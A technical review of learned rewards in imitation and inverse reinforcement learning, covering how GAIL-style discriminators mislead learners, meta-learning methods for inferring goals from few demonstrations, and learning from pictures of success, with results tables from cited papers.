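Inspecting a learned reward could reveal that it is bad before anyone trains a policy on it. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, argue that a reward may be easier to understand than a policy, just as a passenger can know that a taxi is going to the airport without being able to predict its turns. They used saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of an image affects the network's output, to guess what the network was responding to, and then tested those guesses on images they made for the purpose. Their networks learned directly from the true reward values, which is easier than inferring a reward from behaviour.

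In one grid, an agent earned a reward of 1 for covering a goal block, which appeared in one of two corners. The saliency map suggested that the reward network, which received images from before and after each move, used only the second. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned to output 0 if a goal block was visible and 1 if not, because the agent covers the block when it gets there. They confirmed this by deleting the block from an image, which raised the output to nearly 1. When they put blocks in both corners and the agent covered one, the output was close to 0.

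Despite this apparently serious error, a policy trained on the reward in the two-block grid did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The output was still slightly higher when the agent covered a block than when it did not, and that difference was enough to guide the agent. The same reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, because the agent would go straight to that object.

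The video game Seaquest gave a similar result. The network relied mostly on the score display, and its output became much noisier when the researchers removed the display. Yet a policy trained on the learned reward came closer to one trained on the true reward without the display, earning 58 per cent as much, compared with 41 per cent with it. Saliency maps show which changes to an image alter the reward, but many of those changes in reward don't affect which policy is best.

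Mapping a learned reward across the whole environment can reveal gaps in it. *TW-CRL* (2025) plots the rewards that several methods inferred from 35 successful runs through a maze with traps. GAIL, AIRL and maximum entropy IRL gave high rewards only to places on the successful routes and did not identify the traps, which no demonstrator had entered. The paper's method also learns from failed runs, which show where the traps are.

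## How discriminator rewards mislead a learner

Even good demonstrations can lead to a misleading reward, because a discriminator learns to distinguish the expert from the learner rather than success from failure.

### Irrelevant features

Suppose a person recorded all the fork demonstrations in the morning and the robot practises in the afternoon. At first, the discriminator can tell the demonstrations from the robot's attempts by either the light or the fork's position, since the robot rarely moves the fork. As the robot improves, the fork's position becomes less useful for this, but the light remains just as useful. The discriminator comes to rely on the light, which the robot can't change, so the reward depends less and less on what the robot does.

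*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) measured this effect on two simulated robot arms. Human operators demonstrated each task 100 times by remote control, and the discriminator saw images but no actions. Each run lasted 200 steps and scored a point for every step on which the task was complete. GAIL scored about 165 when the arm had to lift a block, but only about 30 when two other blocks also lay on the table.

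The discriminator had memorised where the blocks started in all 100 demonstrations, so it could identify a run as the learner's whenever the blocks started anywhere else. GAIL did much better when practice runs started from the layouts in the demonstrations. The discriminator also misclassified 25 new human demonstrations. Its output was below 0.5 for these but close to 1 for the demonstrations it had trained on. Making the discriminator less flexible is not enough, because it needs the blocks' positions to determine whether the arm has lifted the right one.

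The TRAIL method gives the discriminator the first ten frames of each demonstration and each practice run, which it should be unable to classify. Almost nothing has happened by then, so any feature that separates the two sets must be irrelevant to the task. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, training reverses its loss on them, which pushes it to unlearn the features it used to tell them apart.

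TRAIL scored about 180 with the extra blocks on the table, and it also succeeded when the gripper was a different colour in the demonstrations. It matched the human operators on four tasks, including stacking and insertion, while cloning partly solved only one of the four.

The early frames show differences in lighting or layout, but not those that appear later, such as an operator's habit of pausing before gripping. To handle those, a designer would have to find other examples that contain the irrelevant difference and nothing about the task. TRAIL also depended on random image distortions, such as changes in brightness and cropping. Without them, its score with the extra blocks fell to about 10.

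Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, propose a repair that needs no such examples. It uses data from several settings, which could be different experts or successive versions of the learner. A feature that really reflects the expert's skill should separate expert from learner in the same way in every setting, while a coincidence usually won't. For each setting e, the discriminator therefore minimises

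L_e + λ (dL_e/dw)², evaluated at w = 1

where L_e is its usual loss, w is a number that multiplies its raw output, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a stronger output would reduce the loss in one setting and a weaker output would reduce it in another, the penalty is positive. Training then favours features that are equally informative in both.

On a simulated four-legged ant, the penalty raised GAIL's score from 2,163 to 4,291, almost equal to the expert's 4,304. On HalfCheetah it raised the score from 942 to 2,353, still far below the expert's 9,019. Both results used soft actor-critic. With PPO, a more ordinary smoothness penalty did better on HalfCheetah, scoring 4,118 to this penalty's 2,788. Results on a simple navigation task were mixed, and in one configuration GAIL did better without the penalty than with it at any strength. Ovinnikov and Buhmann left images to future work,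 so it is unclear whether their method would help with problems like the extra blocks.

### Penalising success

GAIL treats every run by the learner as a negative example, even one that completes the task. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, call the successful runs false negatives. These are rare early in training, but every run by a perfect learner is one. In theory, the discriminator should then output 0.5 for both expert and learner. But with a limited set of demonstrations, it can reduce its loss further by memorising their incidental details, and a successful run may then receive as little reward as a failed one.

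The experiments measured the damage in BabyAI, a simulated grid world in which an agent follows written instructions such as "go to the yellow key". The discriminator took the instruction and the whole run as input, and the learner received its reward only at the end. In a diagnostic version, a program used the true outcomes to remove successful runs from the negative examples. The learner still received only the discriminator's reward, but its success rate on the "go to" task rose from 52.3 to 99.5 per cent with about 2,000 demonstrations. Behavioural cloning needed 125,000 demonstrations to pass 99 per cent.

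This filter can't fix the problem because it requires knowing which runs succeeded. Żołna and colleagues instead pair each of the learner's runs with a different instruction and use the mismatched pair as a negative example. A run that reached the yellow key as instructed, for example, almost certainly fails the instruction "go to the red ball". The discriminator could recognise some of these pairs too easily, such as when the instruction mentions an object that isn't in the room. A second discriminator therefore learns to tell complete demonstrations from the same demonstrations cut short.

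The table gives success rates with about 2,000 to 5,500 demonstrations per task, 1/64 of the number that cloning needed to solve each one.

| Method | Go to an object | Pick up an object in a given place | Put one object next to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 67.3% | 65.2% | 26.8% |
| GAIL | 52.3% | 60.4% | 26.9% |
| GAIL with successful runs filtered out | 99.5% | 98.2% | 66.7% |
| Mismatched instructions and second discriminator | 98.9% | 96.5% | 98.2% |

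On the hardest task, mismatched instructions did much better than the filter, so false negatives cannot have been GAIL's only problem there. The mismatched pairs probably also helped the discriminator learn what the instructions mean.

The fix requires a task with several goals. To apply it to a single goal, such as always going to a red ball, the researchers trained the agent to go to many kinds of object and then tested it on the ball. The agent succeeded 98.9 per cent of the time, compared with 78.5 per cent for GAIL, but this approach requires demonstrations of the other goals.

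A learner can also exploit a discriminator trained on mismatched pairs, because the discriminator never trains on the learner's runs with their true instructions. One variant used a single discriminator, trained only on the expert's runs with correct and mismatched instructions. On the hardest task, it succeeded 53.1 per cent of the time with all 250,000 demonstrations, while GAIL reached 94.9 per cent. Żołna and colleagues suspect that the policy was exploiting the discriminator's errors.

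TRAIL deals with false negatives more crudely, by restarting a practice run once the discriminator's score has stayed above the run's median for ten steps. This keeps successful states rare in the learner's data. The version of GAIL that scored 30 with the extra blocks also stopped runs early in this way, so early stopping alone did not solve the problem of irrelevant features.

### Rewards that are always positive or always negative

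Żołna and colleagues gave the reward only at the end of a run, partly to avoid a bias that affects rewards given at every step. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative. If D is 0.5, each step gives a reward of 0.69, so without discounting the reward totals 69 for a run of 100 steps and about 7 for a run that finishes the task in 10. This survival bias rewards the learner for putting off finishing. The alternative reward, log D, is never positive, which causes termination bias and rewards the learner for ending the run quickly, even by failing.

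Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, show that GAIL's reward can favour a detour even when the discriminator is as accurate as possible. In their example, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the run. The learner goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. The expert never makes the backward move, so it earns 0. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of both runs, so D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69. The move to the goal is half of the expert's run and a quarter of the learner's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are

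- expert: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78
- learner: 0.69 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.69 + 0.99³ × 1.10 = 2.44

The learner therefore gains by going round the loop.

In tasks where the goal is to stay alive, the same bias can make imitation look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 and trained a policy without any demonstrations on Hopper, where a run ends if the one-legged robot falls. The policy scored about 1,000, which was roughly a third of the expert's score and more than behavioral cloning achieved. Part of GAIL's success on such benchmarks may therefore come from the sign of its reward.

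Both biases arise because programs usually assign zero reward to everything after a run ends, which is worse than any positive reward and better than any negative one. Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) adds a final state that repeats forever and has the discriminator learn a reward for it. If D is 0.5 everywhere, including in the final state, the learner earns the same total whether it finishes early or late. In a test with a simulated arm and 600 human demonstrations, GAIL's reward without a learned final state failed completely, while DAC quickly learned to imitate the operators.

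Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, recommend the simpler change of using the AIRL reward, log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. Suppose an ideal discriminator gives a reward of R for every expert action and 0 for any other. Near the goal, a learner can alternate between wrong and right actions without finishing, and this yields more reward than finishing whenever the discount factor is above about 0.62. If wrong actions receive −R instead, alternating is always worse than finishing.

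Their tests used five tasks in small grid worlds. In three of them, a run could also end in failure if the agent opened one of three wrong doors, opened a blue door before a red one, or stepped into lava. The table shows success rates over 60 runs from three random seeds.

| Reward | Reach a goal | Find a key, then reach a goal | Choose the red door | Open red, then blue | Avoid lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
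| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| −0.69 per step, no demonstrations | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| DAC | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

A constant penalty solved the simplest task without any demonstrations, so success on that task is not evidence of imitation. DAC may do poorly on the door tasks because all endings lead to the same final state. With a discount factor of 0.99, that state counts as much as 99 ordinary steps, so the reward for ending the run can outweigh the difference between the right door and a wrong one.

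The comparison is not entirely fair to DAC, because Jena and colleagues tested their own version, which did not reuse old runs. Their tasks also never required the agent to stay alive. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that the AIRL reward is mostly negative early in training, when the discriminator easily recognises the learner, so the learner may end its runs early to avoid further penalties. A reward formula that allows both signs can therefore still be biased in practice, and the final state may still need a learned reward.

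Rewards that are never negative are still in use. *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) trains a robot to dodge and uses discriminators to keep its movements natural, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bias towards surviving probably does little harm in that task.

### Flat and shifting rewards

An overly accurate discriminator gives the learner almost no guidance. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* demonstrates this with adversarial motion priors (AMP), a method whose discriminator judges pairs of successive poses without seeing the actions. The researchers trained a simulated humanoid to walk, froze its policy and retrained the discriminator. Within 75 updates the discriminator reached perfect accuracy, and its output for the policy's movements fell to nearly zero.

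In ordinary training, the discriminator only has to separate the expert's movements from the current policy's, so its output for any other movement is largely arbitrary. When the policy next changes, it may produce such movements and receive a misleading reward.

NEAR avoids both problems by learning the reward before the policy starts training:

1. Take pairs of successive states from the expert's recordings and add random noise, at 50 levels from very large to very small.
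2. Train a network to output a single number, called the energy, whose slope points from each noisy sample back towards the original. In NEAR, the energy is highest near the expert's movements.
3. Freeze the network and train a policy by reinforcement learning, with the energy as its reward.

The network isn't trained on the learner's behaviour, so at a given noise level its output for a movement stays the same while the policy trains. Heavy noise is meant to give a useful signal far from the demonstrations, while light noise is meant to give a more precise signal close to them. The program starts with the heaviest noise, reduces it as the policy's return rises, and increases it again if the return falls.

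NEAR was not clearly better than AMP, despite AMP's apparent faults. Both had an average pose error of 0.51 metres on walking. AMP did better on tasks with only one recorded clip, such as a spin kick, where its error was 0.58 metres and NEAR's was 0.78. NEAR did better when the humanoid also had to run to a target. NEAR's researchers say it is unclear why adversarial methods still work about as well. They suggest that the learner's changing behaviour might keep the discriminator from becoming perfect.

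Switching noise levels also brings back some of the instability, because the return often drops when the level changes. NEAR calculates the energy at every level by dividing the output of a single network by the noise level. Switching therefore rescales the reward without changing which of two movements gets more of it, which may be why switching made little difference to walking and running.

*SMP* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a frozen reward, but takes it from a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from recorded movements. As *ExpertGen* (2026) explains, the program adds known noise to a short stretch of the learner's behaviour, and the frozen model predicts what the noise was. A small prediction error means the behaviour resembles the recordings, so it earns a high reward. Averaging over a fixed set of noise levels avoids NEAR's switching. Mu and colleagues trained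 one model on 100 styles of movement and turned it into 100 separate style rewards without further training. The resulting movements were similar in quality to those from the best adversarial methods.

Freezing an ordinary discriminator is riskier because a new policy can exploit its mistakes, which the discriminator no longer learns to correct. *ASE* (2022) froze its discriminator with little exploitation, but its new policies could only combine skills that an earlier policy had learned.

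A stable reward can still leave the goal unclear. In *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) train an energy function on the expert's states and actions. They prove that, for a maximum entropy expert, the function ranks the actions within each state correctly. It can't compare actions across states, because each state adds an unknown amount to the energy, and these amounts could change which policy is best. Their method subtracts a separate baseline for each state, and the resulting reward helped reinforcement learning more than rewards from adversarial IRL did. But this reward captures only the expert's preference among the actions in each state, much like the advantage reward that led the robot into the wall in the blocked-route example.

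### Slow learning and wrong goals

A faulty reward may only slow learning if the best policy under it still completes the task. This is usually true of flat rewards, shifting rewards and false negatives, although any of these can stop a learner from ever becoming reliable. Survival and termination bias can give the most reward to a policy that fails the task, and further training then pushes the learner toward that policy.

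When a discriminator relies on an irrelevant feature that the learner can't control, the learner gets less guidance. In the TRAIL experiments, Żołna and colleagues tested the extreme case, a reward of 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every learner frame. On the simple lifting task, the learner still reached about half of TRAIL's score, probably because its training data included the demonstrations. With the extra blocks, it learned almost nothing. If the learner can control the feature, it may learn to reproduce that feature instead of doing the task, for example by pausing wherever the operator paused.

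The discriminator's accuracy doesn't show which kind of fault is present. *TAD* (2026), which trains robot policies with a discriminator, cautions that accuracy and task success can diverge. Run length is more informative when combined with a measure of success. Jena and colleagues found that under GAIL's reward, runs in all five tasks continued until the time limit. In the four-door task, runs were shorter under log D than under the AIRL reward, but fewer ended at the red door.

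## Inferring a goal from a few demonstrations

Even with 100 demonstrations, GAIL's discriminator could memorise where the blocks started, and one or two demonstrations leave far more room for error. A neural network that computes a reward from camera images can fit a single demonstration by giving a high reward to every image in the recording and a low reward to everything else. That reward makes the demonstration very probable, but it is useless once somebody rearranges the table. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) compares the problem to estimating a whole probability distribution from a few points.

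Limiting the reward to a few hand-picked features reduces the problem, but someone has to pick suitable ones for each new kind of task. Meta-learning instead derives the restriction from demonstrations of many related tasks. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a robot moving around a home has a different destination in each task, but it should always avoid obstacles and keep a reasonable distance from people. Once the robot has learned what the tasks share, a demonstration only has to show how the new task differs.

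In Bayes' rule, the prior, P(goal), comes from the old tasks. This works only if the new task resembles the old ones, and the usual formal assumption is that they all come from the same distribution. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) extends the approach to large populations of interacting agents and includes this assumption in its problem definition.

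### When the old tasks suggest the wrong goal

Suppose a robot was trained in a workshop, where 90 per cent of its tasks involved putting a part at a fixed spot on a bench and 10 per cent involved putting one object beside another. A person then shows it a single demonstration, placing a fork to the right of a plate. The person means "right of the plate", but the demonstration fits "this spot on the table" equally well, so the robot keeps its prior and gives the wrong goal a probability of 0.9.

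A second demonstration helps only if the plate has moved and the fork has moved with it. In the earlier example with 100 possible places and a success worth 3, the new demonstration is about 20 (e³) times as probable if the goal is relative to the plate. The table shows the probability of the wrong reading when the plate is in a new place for each demonstration.

| Share of training tasks with a fixed spot | After 1 demonstration | After 2 | After 3 |
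|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the prior assigns zero probability to the correct goal, so no number of demonstrations can recover it. A neural network rarely assigns a probability of exactly zero, but it may be unable to represent a kind of goal that was absent from training.

*Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) found a similar tendency to repeat training tasks in robot models that follow written instructions. The researchers requested combinations of object and target that were missing from the training demonstrations. When a failed run completed another task, it was usually a demonstrated one with the same object or target. Some runs showed familiar behaviour even when the instruction was blank. Because these models were following instructions, the results are only indirect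 evidence about inferring goals from demonstrations.

### Learning a starting point for the reward

Xu and colleagues' method, MandRIL, looks for initial reward parameters θ that a few steps of IRL can adapt to any task in the family. Training repeats four steps:

1. Pick some training tasks and divide each one's demonstrations into two sets.
2. For each task, start from θ and take one or a few steps of maximum entropy IRL on the first set. With one step, the adapted parameters are φ = θ − α∇L₁(θ), where L₁ is the negative log-probability of the first set and α is the step size.
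3. Calculate L₂(φ), the same loss for the adapted reward on the second set.
4. Change θ to reduce the total of L₂(φ) over the tasks.

The full objective is therefore

minimise over θ: Σ L₂(θ − α∇L₁(θ)), summed over the training tasks

MandRIL trains θ to be easy to adapt, so θ itself can be a poor reward for every task. Ordinary pretraining instead minimises the average loss of θ itself, which favours a compromise between tasks. Adapting θ in only a few steps keeps the new reward close to θ, so θ acts like the centre of a prior. For simple models this is exactly a Gaussian prior, but for deep networks the analogy is only rough.

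The method takes a lot of computation because step 4 differentiates through the IRL update, which depends on how often the best policy under the current reward visits each state. Xu and colleagues calculated these visit frequencies directly, so they needed known dynamics and a fairly small set of states.

The first test of MandRIL used a game world seen from above, with 400 squares. The agent had to reach one of three objects, avoid the other two, and walk on dirt rather than grass. It learned a reward from demonstrations in one layout, and the researchers tested that reward in another. MandRIL worked well with fewer than ten demonstrations, even for objects it had never seen. Learning from scratch needed about 20 demonstrations to do as well.

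The second test used first-person views in simulated houses, with 1,004 training tasks and five demonstrations of each new task. The table gives success rates for planning with the learned reward.

| Method | Fetch an object, known houses | Go to a place, known houses | Fetch an object, new houses | Go to a place, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.4% | 8.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |
| IRL from scratch | 42.4% | 87.9% | 48.1% | 89.9% |
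| IRL after ordinary pretraining | 37.3% | 83.7% | 38.3% | 89.7% |
| MandRIL before adapting | 6.0% | 35.3% | 4.3% | 34.6% |
| MandRIL | 52.3% | 90.7% | 56.3% | 91.0% |

MandRIL helped most with fetching, the harder task. Ordinary pretraining on the same earlier tasks did worse than no pretraining, so related experience can hurt performance if the learner uses it badly. Xu and colleagues also report overall rates for MandRIL of 77.3 per cent in known houses and 82.6 per cent in new ones. These don't match the breakdown by task, which implies about 72 and 80 per cent if the mix of tasks was the same as for the other methods.

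### Turning a demonstration into a task variable

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu et al., 2019) presents PEMIRL, a method that keeps the reward's parameters fixed after training and changes one of its inputs. An encoder q(m | τ) turns a demonstration τ into a short list of numbers, m, which the reward and the policy both take as an extra input. If the tasks differ only in the target's position, m can come to represent that position, although nobody labels the tasks or sorts the demonstrations by task.

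PEMIRL learns the reward with AIRL's discriminator, including its split into g and h. Nothing here stops the network from ignoring m and learning one average reward for all tasks. Yu and colleagues therefore add a term that rewards behaviour from which the encoder can recover m:

maximise: −(mismatch between the expert's runs and the reward's runs, given m) + E[log q(m | τ)]

The mismatch is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. In the second term, τ is a run that the current reward would produce for m. Suppose m has two equally likely values, "left" and "right". If the reward ignores m, the encoder can do no better than chance, and the term is log 0.5, or −0.69. If the two values lead to clearly different runs, the term rises to 0. Apart from a constant, this term is a lower bound on the mutual information between the task variable and the behaviour.

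In each round of training, PEMIRL encodes a batch of demonstrations into values of a latent variable m, runs the policy with those values, and updates the encoder, reward and policy. For a new task, it encodes one demonstration and then either runs the existing policy with the resulting m or trains a new policy on the reward for that m.

Inferring a reward brought little benefit when the environment stayed the same. In a maze with new target positions, PEMIRL scored −7.37, a cloned policy that also received m scored −6.68, and the expert scored −5.21. Yu and colleagues then repeated the moved-wall and disabled-ant tests from the AIRL paper, using one demonstration of each task in the original environment.

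| Method | Maze with moved barrier | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | −5.37 | 331.17 |
| New policy trained on PEMIRL's reward | −9.04 | 152.62 |
| PEMIRL's existing policy | −28.93 | −46.77 |
| Cloned policy with m | −28.61 | −27.86 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's reward, without m | −29.07 | −76.21 |

Only the new policy trained on PEMIRL's reward worked after the changes. The maze result is better evidence of inference from one demonstration than the ant result, because it used 100 training targets and 30 test targets. The ant had only two tasks, walking forwards and backwards, so the demonstration only had to show which of two familiar goals applied. In a separate maze test, removing the information term lowered the score from −14.13 to −39.24.

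Seyed Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel published a similar method, *SMILe*, in the same year. Its discriminator D(s, a, C) trains as in GAIL but also receives one or more demonstrations C of the task. The policy also receives C and learns from the AIRL reward. The discriminator's loss trains the encoder for both networks, because the discriminator receives examples from both the expert and the learner. SMILe has no information term, but training still encourages the discriminator to use C, because without C it can't detect when the policy performs the wrong task well.

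In one test, a simulated cheetah had to run at the speed shown in the demonstrations. With four demonstrations per training task, SMILe missed the target speed by 0.18 on average, while cloning missed by 0.93. The training speeds ranged from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1, and each test speed lay halfway between two neighboring ones, so the test tasks resembled the training tasks.

A harder test required the learner to combine evidence from up to eight demonstrations. An ant saw two lists of four numbers and had to walk to one of two places. A hidden rule for telling the lists apart determined which place was correct. SMILe chose correctly 68 per cent of the time and cloning 50 per cent, no better than chance. The cloned ant could walk to either place but had not learned to infer the rule. Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind recover a policy rather than the expert's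 reward, and that "imitation learning" would be a more accurate name for them.

### Recognising expert behaviour across tasks

With PEMIRL and SMILe, the agent practises in the environments of the training tasks. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) points out that this is often impractical. A company may have recordings of robots cleaning many differently furnished rooms, but it can't easily rebuild the rooms. The paper's method, MPG, uses recordings of other tasks and a few demonstrations of the target task, and the agent practises only in the target task.

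MPG's reward has two parts. One is a discriminator d(τ, s, a), which estimates the probability that a state-action pair is expert behaviour for the task shown in demonstration τ. Training minimises

E[log(1 − d)] over pairs from the same task as τ + E[log d] over expert pairs from other tasks + E[log d] over the learner's own pairs

This pushes d towards 1 when the pair matches the demonstration and towards 0 otherwise. Like the mismatched instructions in BabyAI, the pairs from other tasks force the discriminator to learn what distinguishes one task from another. But MPG also keeps the learner's own behaviour as negative examples, so successful runs still count as failures.

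Far from any expert behaviour, d may be close to 0 everywhere and give no direction. The other part of the reward, p(s), therefore estimates how many steps separate a state from the nearest expert state. Liu and Zhang call it "proximity", but it is a distance, which is 0 at expert states and grows further away. They train a network to make p as large as possible on the states the learner visits, subject to two conditions:

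- p(s) ≤ p(s′) + ζ for every observed move from s to s′, where ζ is the cost of one step.
- p(s) = 0 for every expert state.

Liu and Zhang compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, where the shortest chain sets the limit. If the learner has found paths of three and five steps from some state to an expert state, p can be at most 3ζ. In practice, the program uses penalties to enforce the conditions approximately. It also treats any state the learner visited as an expert state if d is above 0.8 or 0.9, which extends the expert region beyond the few demonstrations.

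The combined reward for going from s to s′ is

R = d(s, a) + λ[p(s) − p(s′)]

In the experiments, ζ was 0.001 and λ was 100, so a step towards expert behaviour adds about 0.1 to the reward and a step away subtracts about 0.1, while d adds between 0 and 1. Without discounting, the distance term is a form of shaping with −λp as the potential, although the theorem does not strictly apply while p is still changing. The discriminator therefore has to identify the goal, and the distance term mainly helps the learner reach it. Because d is never negative, it could cause survival bias if success ended the run.

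Liu and Zhang tested MPG on nine simulated tasks, with 200 demonstrations of each related task. The table compares its success rate, averaged over five random seeds, with that of the best of nine other methods on each task.

| Task | Target demonstrations | MPG | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2 | 94.1% | 96.0% |
| Stack blocks | 25 | 61.6% | 25.9% |
| Open a drawer | 5 | 94.1% | 66.4% |
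| Lock a door | 10 | 57.6% | 52.0% |
| Unlock a door | 5 | 78.6% | 61.4% |
| Slide a plate back | 5 | 63.9% | 35.5% |
| Open a door | 2 | 97.0% | 50.2% |
| Pull a lever | 25 | 93.2% | 52.2% |
| Press a button behind a wall | 10 | 90.5% | 69.0% |
| Average | | 81.2% | 56.5% |

The average lead is 24.7 percentage points. No single rival did as well as the right-hand column. The best rival, a cloned policy that also receives a demonstration, averaged 40.7 per cent. The lead on locking a door is not convincing, because MPG's 95 per cent confidence interval there was plus or minus 31.8 points.

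GAIL averaged 35.9 per cent and PEMIRL 11.0 per cent, but PEMIRL was at a disadvantage because it had to split a fixed training budget across many tasks and could not start from a cloned policy as the other methods did. A discriminator trained only on demonstrations and then frozen averaged 14.6 per cent, which Liu and Zhang attribute to the policy exploiting the discriminator.

MPG did worse when its reward used only the distance or only the discriminator than when it combined them. Without demonstrations from other tasks, MPG did about as well in most environments as with the distance alone, so the discriminator helps mainly because of those demonstrations. Block stacking improved when the number of related tasks rose from two to four but not from four to eight, and on the lever task the number made almost no difference. With 200 demonstrations of the target task, MPG no longer had a clear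 advantage.

MPG can learn a task from a few demonstrations, but it needs millions of practice steps, and the demonstrations must all come from the same kind of robot and setting. Liu and Zhang also warn that nobody can reuse the reward to train a new policy from scratch, because it develops together with the first policy. MPG therefore doesn't produce a lasting description of the goal.

### What each method needs

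| Method | From other tasks | For the new task | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MandRIL | Demonstrations sorted by task, and known dynamics | A few demonstrations, and known dynamics | A reward |
| PEMIRL | Unsorted demonstrations, and practice in their environments | One demonstration, plus practice to train a new policy | A reward and a policy |
| SMILe | Demonstrations sorted by task, and practice in their environments | One or more demonstrations | A policy |
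| MPG | Demonstrations sorted by task | 2 to 25 demonstrations, and millions of practice steps | A policy |

If the true rewards of the old tasks are known, a network can learn to predict rewards directly from behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider et al., 2025) proves that this method approaches the best possible inference as the data grows, if the new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training behaviour. Hard tasks require a lot of data. When a simulated arm had to pick up and place an object, cutting the number of training tasks from 1,280 to 80 reduced its score from 0.78 to 0.50, where 1 means reaching the goal exactly. If the labelled states didn't cover those the policy later explored, the network sometimes inferred a reward that the policy could exploit.

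*Few-Shot Task Learning through Inverse Generative Modeling* (2024) trains a model to generate behaviour from task descriptions. It then freezes the model and, without any practice, searches for the description that best reproduces three to five new demonstrations. This description can combine known tasks or represent an unnamed point between them. The training data must include descriptions, and a separate planner has to turn the generated states into actions.

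A general-purpose model can also supply the prior. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses a vision-language model to guess what a person intended in one to three demonstrations and write each guess as a short program, such as one for putting the utensils in a pot upright in order of size. A motion planner then scores each guess by how sensible the demonstrations would be if that were the goal. It lowers the scores of goals too vague to explain what the person did, much as subtracting log Z does. The vision-language model uses the scores to write better guesses.

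This raised the success rate by 34 percentage points with one demonstration and 28 with three, compared with methods that planned from a vision-language model's predictions without scoring them this way. The planner could only pick up, move and place objects, so the robot could not have done a task such as pouring even if the model had identified it correctly.

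## Inferring a goal from pictures of success

Even a single demonstration requires someone who can do the task. Photographing the finished job is often much easier. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, point out that people can supply examples of success even for tasks they don't know how to perform, since they could find the pictures on the internet. A person can also set up the scene using means the robot lacks, such as a second arm. Eysenbach and colleagues call the general problem example-based control. The learner gets examples of successful states but no reward, and has to find the policy that makes success most likely.

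### What the pictures leave out

A rewired lamp looks the same whether or not the electrician switched off the power first, and a photograph of a laid table won't show a broken glass on the floor outside the frame.

The learner can therefore reach the result in ways nobody wanted. In *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples*, Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated hand to open a door and hammer in a nail, using only examples of the finished state. The hand opened the door by hitting the handle without grasping it, and drove in the nail by throwing the hammer. Either movement would probably have damaged real equipment. To get more skilful behaviour, the researchers changed the controls so that each action moved the hand relative to its current position.

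Pictures also don't show how often the person tried each way of succeeding. By Bayes' rule,

P(success | state) = P(state | success) × P(success) / P(state)

where P(state) is how often the person was in that state, successfully or not. Suppose 80 per cent of someone's pictures of a tidy room show toys on a high shelf and 20 per cent show them on a low one. If the person used the high shelf in 80 per cent of all attempts, the two shelves are equally good. If they used each shelf half the time, the high shelf is four times as likely to count as a success.

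Eysenbach and colleagues note that earlier methods implicitly assumed that the person visits each state as often as the robot does. A robot that mostly works near the floor would then infer that high shelves are better, when the person may use them because they are easier to reach.

### Recognising success from five pictures

Xie and colleagues' method for the fork task, few-shot learning of objectives (FLO), learns a success classifier. This is a network f that takes a camera image o and outputs the probability that the task is complete. Five pictures of success are not enough to train one from scratch, because a network could fit them perfectly by giving every image a probability of 1. FLO therefore learns from the successes and failures of many other tasks, with the same two-level training as MandRIL. For each training task, it adapts shared parameters θ to a few successes oₖ. With one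 gradient step, the adapted parameters are

θ′ = θ − α∇ Σ L(1, f(oₖ; θ))

where α is the step size and L is the cross-entropy loss, equal to −log f for a success and −log(1 − f) for a failure. Training then looks for the θ whose adapted versions do best on other images from the same tasks:

minimise over θ: Σ L(yₙ, f(oₙ; θ′ᵢ)), summed over the training tasks i and their test images n

where yₙ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The adaptation uses only successes, but the test images include failures, so the second formula also penalises false alarms. Training therefore favours a θ from which a small step towards the successes still leaves failures with a low score. For a new task, Xie and colleagues give the program five successes, and it only has to adapt θ to them.

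The resulting probabilities are not always reliable, so the learner gets a reward only when the classifier is confident:

R(o) = f(o; θ′) if f(o; θ′) is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise

With a threshold of 0.8, an image that scores 0.7 gives a reward of 0, and one that scores 0.9 gives a reward of 0.9. The researchers chose the threshold using a separate set of tasks. For a longer job, such as arranging three objects, the robot works toward one classifier's goal until that classifier detects success, then moves on to the next.

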